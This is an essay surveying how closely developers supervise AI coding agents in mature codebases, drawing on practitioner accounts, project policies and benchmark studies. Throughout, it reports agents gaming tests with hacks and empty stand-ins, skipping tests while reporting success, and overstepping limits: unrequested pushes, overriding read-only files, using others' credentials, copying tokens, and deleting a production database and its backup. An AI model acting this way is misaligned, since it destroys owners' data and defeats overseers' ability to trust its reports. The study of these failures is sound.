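Lopopolo acknowledges that he doesn't know how well the architecture of a program written entirely by agents holds together over years, which is the largest gap in the case for free rein. When he wrote that, the code in the repository was at most about five months old.

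### Peter Steinberger's practice

Peter Steinberger, the developer behind the AI agent OpenClaw, came to a similar approach with a simpler setup. In a December 2025 post, *Shipping at Inference-Speed*, he wrote that his output was limited mostly by "inference time and hard thinking" (inference time is how long the model takes to produce its answer). According to one summary of the post, also titled *Shipping at Inference-Speed*, he watches the agent's output as it streams past, rarely reads the code, and inspects key parts when he needs to. He concentrates on architecture and design, according to another summary.

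He insists that agents be able to check their own work. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter that interviewed him, reports that he sets up his projects so that an agent can compile the program, run it and validate the result. When other people send him pull requests, he is more interested in the prompts than the code. He says he learned to tolerate code that isn't quite how he would have written it while running PSPDFKit, a company of more than seventy people, where he couldn't write all the code himself.

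This goes further than the vibe coder's glance at the screen, since automatic checks decide much of what gets into the codebase. But agents can largely run these checks, and often write them, on their own.

In February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. Michels and colleagues advise reading what he has written since with that interest in mind, though the December post predates the announcement. They also report that in May 2026, three developers were running around a hundred Codex agents at once on OpenClaw to review every pull request, bug report and commit. Their bill for thirty days was $1,305,089, or about $14,500 per developer per day. The developers defended it as the deliberate price of automating so much.

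### The case for not reading every line

Lopopolo's argument starts from the premise that human attention is the one thing a software team can't buy more of. In Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* (2026), the transcript of a talk, he says he can manage about three agent sessions at a time. Agents spend most of their time waiting if somebody has to approve every step. Without those approvals they can work through the night, and his team regularly saw an agent spend more than six hours on one task. He told Aakash about a refactoring that ran for about sixty hours with only two prompts after the first. He thinks it would have taken him three weeks.

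The bill for OpenClaw shows that this argument assumes agents are cheap to run, since attention is the scarce resource only when they are. OpenAI's own engineers have no usage limits, but Latent Space puts the price of Lopopolo's billion tokens a day at two to three thousand dollars. Many owners of old software, and nearly all volunteers, would run out of money before attention.

A team that can afford it can stay in control without reading every change. Lopopolo compares himself to the technical lead of a 500-person organisation, who reads a sample of the merged code to learn what the teams are struggling with. His role is like that of the department head in the objection to Willison, and sampling suits part of it. If agents keep writing their own versions of the same helper function, a reader will see it in any fifty pull requests. Sampling is much worse at finding a single wrong line,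 like the thirty-second default in the timeout example, and in a mature codebase one such line can cause most of the damage.

Willison replied to the department head that somebody further down has to understand the code. At times, Lopopolo could not have named anyone on his team who did. He says he often lost track of the state of the code, and once discovered that a colleague's agent had replaced the tool his own agents used to control the program. He had been using the replacement without noticing. The team's seven members now each spend 45 minutes a day telling one another what has changed, which uses more than five hours a day in total of the attention they set out to save.

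The second half of the argument is that a fault should lead to a lasting change. Correcting a diff fixes only that diff, because the agent won't remember the correction in its next session. Lopopolo therefore asks why the agent made the mistake. He might then write the rule down, give it to a reviewing agent or, best of all, turn it into a check that fails when the rule is broken. He says in the London talk that he aims never to "give the same review feedback twice". Every night, agents search the day's review comments, interruptions and failed builds for rules that are still missing.

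Missing timeouts were one such fault. After an alert about a network call that had waited too long, Lopopolo had Codex add a timeout to that call and also change the reliability document to require one on every network call. This is better than fixing only the one call if the mistake is likely to recur, but it doesn't depend on free rein. In the timeout example, the owner read every line and still added a sentence about long-running requests to the instruction file. People who read everything can improve the process too, and reading is one way they find out what to improve. Free rein adds pressure to make these improvements, because a team that won't read the next diff can't put off writing the rule.

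A linter applies a rule to every line that any agent writes, which no human reviewer can match, but it does so even where the rule is wrong. An interviewer at Latent Space raised this with Lopopolo, saying that a team can write a permanent rule without having thought of the exceptions. Lopopolo answered that his prompts let agents push back. In the old HTTP library, a rule that every network call must have a timeout would have required the default that the owner removed. An agent could push back on that rule only if it knew about the users with long-running requests.

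Old code is a further difficulty, since thousands of its lines may already break a new rule when a team introduces it. Böckeler doubts that adding a harness to such a codebase is always worth the effort. She expects it to be like running an automatic code checker for the first time on an existing program and getting more warnings than the team can handle. The OpenAI team could set its rules before it had much code. Lopopolo warns that his results depend on the structure of this repository and shouldn't be expected elsewhere "without similar investment". He told Aakash that going straight from a product description to a finished feature won't give good results in any existing codebase today.

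He does think owners of older software can start on the same path. AI Engineer reports that he advises them to have agents write tests for what the program already does, then automate whatever people spend the most time waiting for or repeating. He told the London audience that he had begun to hand over routine maintenance of some of his own older open-source libraries, though so far without the reviewing agents. This is a modest trial, limited to a few small libraries with one expert owner, but it does involve existing code.

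The remaining argument is that fast agents make mistakes quick to correct. Symphony, a tool the team built for handing tasks to agents, has a setting for changes that a person rejects. It deletes the whole attempt, and an agent starts again once somebody has worked out what was missing. Lopopolo applies the same reasoning to merging: with so many changes in progress, he would rather fix a bad one afterwards than delay the good ones, although he calls this irresponsible for a team that produces changes slowly.

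Speed was only one reason the team's mistakes did so little harm. Most of its users were colleagues, and a merged mistake couldn't reach them until a person had tried the program and released it. Lopopolo also confirmed to Latent Space that the team wasn't running a service that had to stay up almost without interruption. If the HTTP library had shipped with the thirty-second default, an agent could have fixed it within minutes of the first complaint, but it couldn't have recovered the requests that other people's programs had dropped since the release.

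## The middle view: autonomy set by what a mistake would cost

Many old repositories contain both code where a mistake could do lasting harm, such as a billing system, and code where it would hardly matter, such as a script that draws charts for a weekly meeting. People who take the middle view would supervise an agent closely on the first kind and loosely on the second.

### Review as a proxy

A colleague asked Yang what to do about tlparse, a tool that turns logs from PyTorch's compiler into web pages. Agents had made it easy to add features, but few people knew enough Rust or JavaScript to review the code. The colleague wondered whether to stop merging these changes and tell people to vibe-code their own versions.

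Yang replied in *Vibe Coding Design Study* that a team should ask whether it matters that the code is good. He considers "When is it acceptable not to review code?" the wrong question because review is only a proxy for that concern. In his view, the stakes are high if the code does something irreversible, has many users, handles money or private data, runs automatically, or has no automated tests. They are low if the code is for personal use, will soon be thrown away, produces output that anyone can easily check, or is trivial to return to an old version.

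Most software has some features from each list. tlparse can do little direct harm because it only reads a log and writes web pages. But engineers all over Meta use it to diagnose failures, new versions reach them automatically, and most of them don't know how to run an old one. Yang advises finding the high-stakes aspects and focusing effort there.

He also thinks reviews less thorough than a careful line-by-line reading can be worth doing. Where the stakes are high, he steers the agent as closely as he did when he worked on spmd_types. If the agent runs alone for an hour, he says, the result isn't his code and he has to work to make it his. Where the details matter less, he checks the overall design and doesn't look for the kinds of mistake that models rarely make. When he doesn't look at the code at all, he spends most of his time using the program to see whether it works.

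Yang applied this to two pending changes to tlparse. He agreed with approving a slightly messy one because it was unlikely to disturb anything else. The other added a lot of JavaScript that he thought was vibe-coded. He wanted evidence that people had tried it, though he didn't ask for anyone to read it all, and he suggested moving it somewhere with lower stakes first.

This last suggestion may be the most useful one for an old codebase, because it gives the owner a way to lower the stakes. A team that keeps experimental features apart from stable ones, or lets users switch back to an earlier version when an update breaks something, can safely give agents more freedom.

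For code that does need a reader, Yang's *Read Less, Steer More* advises programmers to stop treating the agent's output as somebody else's code. Yang gave this advice to junior programmers who had asked him how to get better at reading all the code their agents produced. If they decide how each part should look and make the agent do it that way, the agent is only a very fast typist, and reading its output is like reading what they have just written themselves. Unlike vibe coders, who save effort by giving up on understanding the code, they are supposed to understand every line because they were involved in producing it. He recommends that beginners spend some time with "accept edits" switched off and read each edit as it arrives, although he thinks modern agents generally work better with it on.

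### People on the loop

One person can't steer several agents this closely, so two writers at Thoughtworks propose that people work "on the loop". In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) contrasts this with working outside the loop, as vibe coders do, and working in the loop, where people inspect what the agent writes. Someone in the loop who dislikes a piece of code fixes it or tells the agent to, while someone on the loop changes the harness that produced it, as Lopopolo does when he turns a review comment into an automatic check. Morris expects that agents will start proposing changes to the harness themselves and that people will eventually let some of these through automatically. He concedes that for routine work this might end up looking a lot like vibe coding.

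Thoughtworks' *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding* compares the developer to a manager. The developer sets a goal, such as making a service respond 20% faster, and has one agent write the code and another verify it. The developer steps in only when a dashboard shows a missed target or the agents disagree. Since dashboards may not show everything, the developer also picks three complex pull requests at random each week and reads them closely.

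Neither writer reports how this worked for an actual team. The numbers in the examples show why autonomy has to depend on the stakes. In one example, the dashboard alerts the developer only when an agent's success rate drops below 98%. Unless it is configured to weight them differently, it counts a lost payment and a misaligned button as one failure each. Reading three complex pull requests a week doesn't help much either, because if a team merges sixty, each has a one in twenty chance of being read. To protect a payment system, the owner would have to set a much stricter limit there than elsewhere, or read every change to it.

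### Reviewing the specification first

In specification-driven development, people do most of the careful reading before any code exists. They review a document that describes what the change must do, and usually a plan for making it. Agents then write the code and tests from these.

Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, call the specification a contract between people and agents, kept under version control like the code. They object that in vibe coding the reasons for a change disappear with the chat, so reviewers and later maintainers have to guess the intention from the diff. With a specification, they can compare the change with what the team agreed. Díaz and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study that measures the effects of working this way. They drew mostly on talks, practitioners' reports and preprints, and present their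 account as a first step rather than a validated theory.

How much control a specification gives depends on what people put in it. Morris notes that in some versions of the practice, people specify only the outcome and leave the method to the model, which he considers much the same as vibe coding.

Even a careful specification can omit a requirement. Software Mansion's *First steps in mature projects* describes adding a list of the user's tasks to the home screen of Expensify, an open-source app. The programmer had the agent map the existing code, ask clarifying questions and write a plan, then had the plan reviewed in a separate session. The agent wrote tests before the feature. An automated review found only afterwards that Expensify marks deleted tasks as deleted instead of erasing them, so the new list had to filter them out. The requirements had covered where the tasks came from and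 where the list should appear, but hadn't mentioned deleted tasks.

### Two owners' accounts

Apache SkyWalking is a nine-year-old open-source program for monitoring other software, with hundreds of installations in production. SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project*, published in March 2026, describes how a maintainer used agents to replace the engine behind the small languages it uses to process data. The agents changed about 77,000 lines in ten large pull requests over about five weeks. The maintainer says that, by conventional estimates, the work would have taken a senior engineer five to eight months.

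The maintainer first decided that agents could rebuild the internals however the plan required, but had to keep the languages' syntax, the configuration keys and the metric names exactly the same, because users had built dashboards and alerts on them. Claude Code then proposed a plan for each major change and wrote code only after the maintainer had approved the plan. A test ran more than 1,290 expressions through the old and new engines and required identical results. Google's Gemini reviewed every major pull request, and Codex checked the tests.

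The maintainer read the plans, watched Claude's output as it worked, and reviewed how the code reached its results, but doesn't claim to have read all 77,000 lines. Approving the plan wasn't enough, because when Claude ran into something that conflicted with the plan, it improvised a workaround without mentioning the conflict. The maintainer regularly had to stop Claude, correct the plan and start again. Claude sometimes passed a test with a hack that worked only for that case. It also wrote tests whose expected values matched its own mistakes, some of which Codex caught.

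The maintainer concludes that the rewrite broke nothing for existing users, but the account doesn't include a count of bugs that users found later. The rewrite was also unusually well suited to this method, because the old engine could supply the right answer for every expression. Most changes are supposed to alter what a program does, so the old version can't be used to check whether the new behaviour is correct.

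The founder of iximiuz Labs, a site with tutorials and practice environments for programmers, supervised agents much more closely. In about a month, the three-year-old codebase grew from roughly 100,000 lines to 150,000, and agents wrote the great majority of the new code. The founder usually ran one agent at a time and says all changes to this codebase have to be proofread. At that pace, proofreading everything means reading about 1,700 lines every day, so some of it was presumably quick.

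The reading did find serious problems. For a new author profile, the founder described in detail what authors should be able to see and edit, and let Claude Code work out the rest. It returned about 2,000 lines that worked but had around a dozen faults, including a confusing extra field in the database and a security hole that let an author's profile link run a script in a visitor's browser. The founder had also asked for unique author nicknames. Claude Code couldn't add that rule because some existing records had blank names, so it skipped the relevant tests and reported success.

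The founder put all the faults into one long prompt and let the agent fix them by itself, which went badly. The founder then threw the change away and dealt with the faults one at a time, and that worked. The whole feature took two days, and the founder thinks it would have taken a week by hand.

A precise goal and good tests didn't guarantee success either. The founder wanted the site to store files on Google's cloud with customer-supplied encryption keys, and already had fast, thorough tests for this. Claude Code and Codex both failed after long unattended runs, and Claude Code said the requirements were impossible to meet. The founder then asked Claude Code for a version without the encryption keys and, once that worked, asked it to add them, which took only a few small changes. These agents were from late 2025, and newer ones may well manage the whole task at once, but smaller steps helped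 here even though automatic tests could check the result.

### What projects ask of contributors

An owner working alone can decide case by case how much autonomy to give an agent, but a project that accepts code from strangers has to write its limits down. LLVM and the Linux kernel both hold the submitter responsible for reviewing agent-written code, though they differ on disclosure and on what an agent may do by itself.

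LLVM adopted its policy after a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025, according to its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Contributors must label substantial amounts of generated content, and the project strongly recommends that they write their change descriptions themselves. They may not use AI on issues marked "good first issue", which LLVM reserves for newcomers to learn on. The policy also bans automated reviewers that publish comments no person has checked.

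The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. They should expect more scrutiny the more of a contribution a tool generated automatically. Each maintainer decides how to handle such a change, and may treat it like any other, ask for extra testing or reject it. The kernel allows more automation in review than LLVM does. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that the kernel project has introduced a review bot and runs several models on each patch.

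For most of 2026, kernel contributors also had to put an "Assisted-by" label on AI-assisted changes. Only about 10% of changes in the latest development cycle carried it, according to LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*, while one maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors were using language models. The maintainers agreed on 8 October to drop the label, and the kernel's page on coding assistants no longer includes the requirement. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that people learn from a rule what is expected of them, even if some ignore it. Torvalds answered that he expects people to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. Under the guidelines on generated content, contributors are still asked to be open about their tools.

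Other projects ban AI-generated code altogether. The NetBSD operating system has done so since 2024, and the computer maker System76 bans AI content in its COSMIC desktop, the Russian site iXBT reported in *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026).

LLVM and the kernel both require contributors to read the code they submit, even when a change is low-stakes, and high stakes can add further checks. LLVM applies its rule even to documentation, which fits its concern for reviewers' time, since even harmless changes take time to review. For his own work, Torvalds is closer to Yang. According to iXBT, he enjoys using AI on a guitar-pedal project but urges caution with anything real and important.

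### The settings for four kinds of work

Here is one way to apply Yang's criteria to the four settings an owner controls. The rows are starting points, and a particular tool or script might need stricter settings.

| | Size of the task | When a person looks | What the person reads | What decides the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script | The whole script | After it runs | The output, compared with a few known answers | Usually there is no merge |
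| Internal tool | One feature | At the plan, then before release | The plan, the tests and any code that changes stored data | Tests, and a colleague trying it |
| Payment path | One small change | Before accepting each change | Every changed line and its tests | The owner's approval, once the tests pass |
| Data migration | One step | Before the merge, after a rehearsal, and again before the real run | Every line, and the data before and after the rehearsal | The owner's approval of the code and the rehearsal |

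A data migration, which moves or converts stored records, needs more than a careful reading. A short script may correctly handle every record the owner has in mind but destroy a few entered in an odd format years ago. Running it first on a copy of the real data can reveal this. The damage can happen when the script runs rather than when it is merged, so the agent shouldn't be able to start the real run itself. The owner should also have a backup and know that it can be restored.

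The right level of autonomy is hardest to set for internal tools, partly because the alternative may be worse. In *Same Loop, Different Name*, Glaser asks whether it is okay to ship agent-written code that replaces an Excel table nobody ever reviewed, a question he says makes rooms go quiet. The new code could easily be safer, though a program can spread a mistake further than a spreadsheet on one person's computer.

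### Judging the stakes beforehand

Choosing a row means judging the stakes before the agent starts, and a task's name can be a poor guide to them. Somebody added syntax highlighting, which colours code to make it easier to read, to tlparse. The feature sounded harmless, but it made very long files slow to process and the output harder to search, and Yang had to revert it. The author profile at iximiuz Labs also looked routine, yet it involved the database structure and links that one user enters and others click.

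It is harder to judge how much harm a mistake would do in an old program, because its owner may not know what depends on a piece of code. In the timeout example, two plug-ins imported a function that was supposed to be private. The potential harm can also grow while the code stays the same. A script vibe-coded for one afternoon's use may be running every night a year later, and nobody has had a reason to read it.

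An owner can rely less on foresight by waiting for the diff before deciding whether a change needs review. For example, CI could require human review of any change that touches the database structure, the login code or a public interface, whatever the task was called. Under that rule, the author profile would have gone to a reviewer because it added a database field, but the syntax highlighting would probably have passed without review.

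Yang's idea of lowering the stakes is better protection against a wrong guess. If everyone could switch back to yesterday's tlparse, a slow new version would be a brief nuisance. But rolling back doesn't recover leaked data or dropped requests. Where a mistake could do such harm, or the owner can't tell who depends on the code, the sensible default is to read every line. Those conditions may apply to most of the code in a twenty-year-old program.

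### What the three views disagree about

Two owners can agree about what a mistake would cost and still choose different ways of working, because they expect different answers to these questions:

- Do agents keep to the task? Loose supervision in a low-stakes folder is safe only if the agent stays there. During the storage work at iximiuz Labs, Claude Code tried to downgrade a library without asking.
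- Can tests find what a careful reader would? Free rein largely depends on it, while Yang would want to read high-stakes code even if they could.
- Can people read as fast as agents write? If they can't, supervised editing may turn into approving code that nobody has understood.
- Do small steps save the owner time, counting the prompts, the reading and the later repairs?
- What happens to the code, and to the owner's grasp of it, over months and years? At a Thoughtworks retreat described by Infrastructure as Code (2026), experienced practitioners were still arguing about whether code design matters once agents do the maintenance.

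## Do agents keep to the task they were given?

An agent can exceed its task in two ways. It can over-edit, changing more of the repository than the task asked for, as the agent in the timeout example did when it replaced the quotation marks in `headers.py`. It can also act outside the repository, for instance by pushing code to a shared server, deleting data or changing a system that people are using. Eight of the 13 developers Huang and colleagues observed said agents may do more than the user asks.

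A narrow prompt mainly helps prevent over-editing, because it leaves the agent less to interpret. A sandbox or a missing password blocks actions outside the repository, however the agent interprets the prompt. But a sandbox doesn't distinguish requested edits from unrequested ones, so it would have let the agent reformat all of `headers.py`.

Reading the diff also protects against only one of the two failures. The owner can see an over-edit there and reject it before the merge, but a deleted database doesn't show up in the diff, and the data is gone before anyone starts reading.

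### How much models change beyond the fix

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small faults, such as a wrong comparison or list index, into each of 400 short Python functions. They therefore knew the smallest correct repair for each function, which never changed more than two lines. They asked leading models to fix the functions, then compared each repair that passed the tests with the smallest one.

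The study's main measure counts the tokens a model inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version of the function. The excess is this figure minus the same figure for the smallest repair. If a function has 100 tokens, one of them wrong, and the model replaces 21, the excess is 0.21 minus 0.01, or 0.20. The average excess across 50 model configurations was 0.195, or about a fifth of the function beyond what the fix needed.

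To fix a one-line error in one function, GPT-5.4 removed five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to handle missing values. The one-line repair passes the same five tests. GPT-5.5 in its High setting also changed more than it needed to, even though it fixed 82% of the functions. Its excess editing was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7.

The researchers also had a model sort the 530 most heavily over-edited repairs by what the extra changes did, with many repairs falling into more than one group. About 64% added checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task afresh instead of patching the existing code, and 35% changed what the function returned or what else it affected. Changes of this last kind, like the thirty-second default in the timeout example, are the most worrying for a mature codebase because all 530 repairs had passed their tests.

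Some large repairs are legitimate alternatives, so one person audited 100 large repairs without knowing which model wrote each. About 82% of the repairs the auditor could decide on contained unnecessary edits.

### Whether telling them to hold back helps

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with a request to keep as much of the original code as possible. The average excess fell by a third, to 0.131, and all 50 configurations edited less. The share of functions they fixed also rose slightly, by 2.3 percentage points. An owner has little reason to leave this request out of the instruction file.

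Two thirds of the excess remained, though. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking were also explicitly told to debug minimally, and each fault was on a single line. They passed more than 76% of the tests, but fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary. Letting models make repeated attempts or work as agents didn't help much.

An agent in a mature repository can change thousands of files, so it has more room to over-edit than a model working on a single function. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares agents' patches in whole repositories with reference solutions. The larger Claude configurations more often matched the scope of the reference, whereas successful runs with Qwen models frequently exceeded it. A codebase's owner can therefore reduce over-editing partly by choosing a different model.

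*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real use. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, in which a model found 16,118 episodes where a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of these episodes and gone beyond the stated scope in 10%. For example, one developer wanted a minimal database change that would let a single column be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration procedure.

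These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents exceed a task, and they exclude cases where the developer undid the extra work without complaining. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became rarer per user message. Overreach made up a smaller share of them, while broken constraints made up a growing share. Agents seem to have improved faster at writing code than at respecting limits on it.

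Agents also tend to treat questions as requests. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a model play the user from there. When this simulated user asked only how and why questions, Kimi K3 edited files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. The agents probably edited program code in fewer sessions than this, because a person who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three where the agent had changed only comments or documents.

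When an owner following Karpathy's routine asks for several approaches, the agent may implement one instead of listing them. The owner then has to read a diff before choosing an approach. Plan mode largely prevents this.

### One developer's log

A developer who writes on techtrenches.dev counted 32 corrections that Claude Code's work needed over 17 pull requests in two repositories. All were made after the agent had finished implementing something, and they covered code, appearance, process, failed builds and merges. For example, the agent used a ready-made icon where the design called for a custom one, and made a dark button white. It also pushed code to the remote repository twice without asking.

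The two pushes went beyond the task, while most of the other errors the developer describes were mistakes in carrying it out. None of the 32 became a production bug. Afterwards the developer wrote a rule forbidding the agent to commit, push or open a pull request without an explicit instruction, even if the plan lists that step. An owner who approves a plan containing "commit and push" may not realise the agent could take the approval as permission.

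This is one developer's count, with no comparison, and that developer already had agents review the plans and the code. Another owner might have found far more or fewer faults in the same pull requests. The log does show that an agent can push unrequested code even under an attentive, experienced supervisor.

### How early rules lose their hold

An agent can also stop following a written rule during a session. Thoughtworks gives the example of a project that uses session tokens to keep users logged in. The project's rule is to store these tokens in `httpOnly` cookies, which scripts on the page can't read, and never in the browser's `localStorage`. The rule is easy to follow while it is nearly the only instruction in the context window.

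Then somebody asks how login works. The agent loads a long security guide, searches the code, opens several files and collects a failing test log. Later in the same session, it adds a "remember me" checkbox and writes the token to `localStorage`. The rule is still in the context window, unlike an instruction that compaction has dropped, but so much other text surrounds it that it no longer influences the model.

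The example is invented, but experiments have found something similar. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with a rule that every new or changed function must begin with a particular comment. The rule was unambiguous, and a program could check whether the agent had followed it. In the main test, with Sonnet 4.6, the agent followed it in only about two thirds of the functions. Neither the length of the instruction file, which ranged from 25 to 500 lines, nor the rule's position in it made a detectable difference.

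How much the agent had already written did matter. With each further function, the odds that it followed the rule fell by about 5.6%. At that rate, an agent that starts at 70% compliance would be at about 57% ten functions later. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, and the pattern was uneven, with a steep fall in one task and no steady decline in another. Opus 4.7, a newer model, complied in 82% of functions, but it ran in a different version of Claude Code and often asked a question instead of writing code.

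The agent did worst on the only task that consisted mainly of changing existing code, where it followed the rule in 45% of functions. It followed the rule in 71% of functions on a comparable task that involved building a new page. This is a reason not to assume that an agent that complies in a new project will comply as often in an old one, though one pair of tasks can't establish that working on old code reduces compliance.

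Agents may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn of a conversation and 33% at the sixteenth, but included a required incident number every time. The experiment wasn't specific to coding agents, and compliance hardly fell in one of the other models. But most limits on scope are prohibitions ("don't touch the other files"), so an owner who sees the agent still running the tests as instructed might wrongly assume it is also staying within scope.

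Thoughtworks recommends giving searches to a second agent, which returns only a short summary to the main session. Yang's habit of clearing the context after every diff serves the same purpose, and is easier to maintain with small tasks than during a six-hour run. A short context isn't a complete remedy, because in half of McMillan's sessions with an omission, the first one came by about the fourth function. A rule that a program can check, like the one about `localStorage`, is safer in a linter such as the OpenAI team's.

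### Actions outside the repository

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents 500 harmless tasks that each included a chance to do something the user hadn't authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds some rubbish, some project files and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which an agent did something unauthorised. The last column gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

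| Agent | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 10.0 | 13.1 | 71.6 |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 73.5 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 74.8 |

OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped far less often than the other agents tested and completed at least as many tasks. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 28% of runs in Claude Code and 1% in OpenHands, so the software around the model made a large difference. The test didn't include the classifier now used in Claude Code's auto mode.

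A second benchmark gives a reason not to use this table to choose an agent. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised actions in about 20% of harmless tasks overall, and in 57% for the worst combination, OpenHands with the model GLM-5. Both benchmarks use situations chosen to tempt agents to overstep, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower.

Stating the scope in the prompt can also help. In 76 hand-built scenarios, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt specified what it was allowed to touch, but did so in 17% of runs without that statement. In the larger and more varied set of tasks, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points.

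Lim and Neo tested how well a written prohibition works. They gave their three models a feature to build that required changing a read-only file. The models overrode the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, perhaps because they thought it was a mistake. When the project's instructions prohibited changing read-only files or their permissions, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra never did so, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 sessions. Such a rule is worth writing, but that failure rate is far too high for actions that can't be undone.

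Companies have lost data this way. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment, according to Qu and colleagues. They also describe a 2026 case at PocketOS, where an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude, erased the production database during a migration without stopping for a person to confirm the command. Jer Crane, who reported the incident publicly, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent also erased the backup, which was on the same storage volume.

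The companies that build the models have disclosed less damaging cases. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which a user had asked the model only to keep a job running. When the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it. Anthropic reported rare attempts by Claude Mythos 5 to get around restrictions in order to finish what a user had asked for. Both companies found these cases by monitoring their own internal use, so outsiders can't check how rare they are.

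### Whether isolation is enough

Owners who favour free rein can reply that they can limit the damage without anyone reading code. An agent without the production password can't delete the production database. If it works on an isolated machine, it can break only that machine, and a backup restores what it deletes.

For actions outside the repository, the reply is largely right. Reading every line wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database, and approving every command is a weak safeguard if people are as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment. The field study also suggests that serious damage is rare. In 90.5% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' sessions, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust. Of the 16,118 episodes, 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, including finalising a release without confirmation and deleting uncommitted work.

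But developers were watching many of these sessions, which may partly explain the low rate of damage. Users had to push back in 91% of the cases where the logs show a problem being resolved. Among cases that involved damage, the damage reached external systems in 7.8% of those from the command line, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, compared with 1.6% of those in code editors.

Backups also need to be isolated from the agent. PocketOS had a backup, but the agent could reach it. Limiting the credentials an owner deliberately gives an agent may not be enough either. In another of Lim and Neo's tests, the user's own credentials failed and a colleague's were in a nearby file. The agent used the colleague's credentials in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, depending on the model, and in some of the other sessions it never found them. It is safest to assume that an agent may use any credentials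 stored on its machine.

Some tasks can't be isolated. An agent that migrates live data eventually needs access to it, and one that publishes releases needs permission to publish. If an agent publishes a secret, restoring a backup won't undo that. For these steps, a person or a separate program has to give final permission.

The reply doesn't address over-editing. An agent confined to a sandbox, with no passwords and perfect backups, can still write a login token to `localStorage` or change what a function returns. The faulty line then reaches users through an ordinary, authorised release. Limits on which files a change may touch would catch some of this. A CI rule could have rejected the edits to `headers.py`, for example, but not the thirty-second default, which was in the function the owner had asked the agent to change.

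## Can tests replace reading the code?

Owners who favour free rein rely mostly on tests, rather than reading the code, to catch faulty lines. The fullest public example on a mature codebase is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs packages and prepares code for the web. In May 2026, agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust.

Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and directed the port, works for Anthropic and did much of the work with a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. Most of the details of the port come from him or Anthropic.

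### How agents ported Bun

Sumner started Bun in 2021, and people now download it 22 million times a month. He wanted to leave Zig because of memory bugs. Zig programmers must specify when to free each piece of memory, and Bun sometimes freed memory too early, twice or never, causing crashes and leaks. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects code that uses memory after freeing it, except in passages marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for preventing such errors.

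Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. He asked for a literal translation that kept the old structure, so that people who understood the Zig code would also understand the Rust.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. The guide has about 600 lines, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and includes rules such as a ban on Rust's standard file and network functions, because Bun does that work itself. Agents then proposed a lifetime (how long its memory stays valid) for every field of every data structure. Two more agents challenged each proposal, and the results went into a table for the translating agents to consult. Sumner read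 over both the guide and the table himself.

Next, in a trial on three files, one agent translated each file, two others compared the result with the original and the porting guide, and a fourth made the corrections. According to Anthropic's guide to code migrations (2026), another agent translated three files "like a senior Rust engineer", without the porting guide, and the differences between the versions became new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through all 1,448 files.

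The full run went wrong within two minutes because many agents were working in the same folder. One ran `git stash`, which sets aside all uncommitted changes, including other agents' work. Another restored stashed changes, and then one ran `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. Sumner had Claude forbid every git command except committing a specific file, and then split the work between four copies of the repository with 16 agents in each.

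At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two agent reviewers checked every line before it was committed, but nobody had yet tried to run any of it. When the compiler first ran, it reported about 16,000 errors, which the 64 agents divided among themselves. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the practice stopped within hours.

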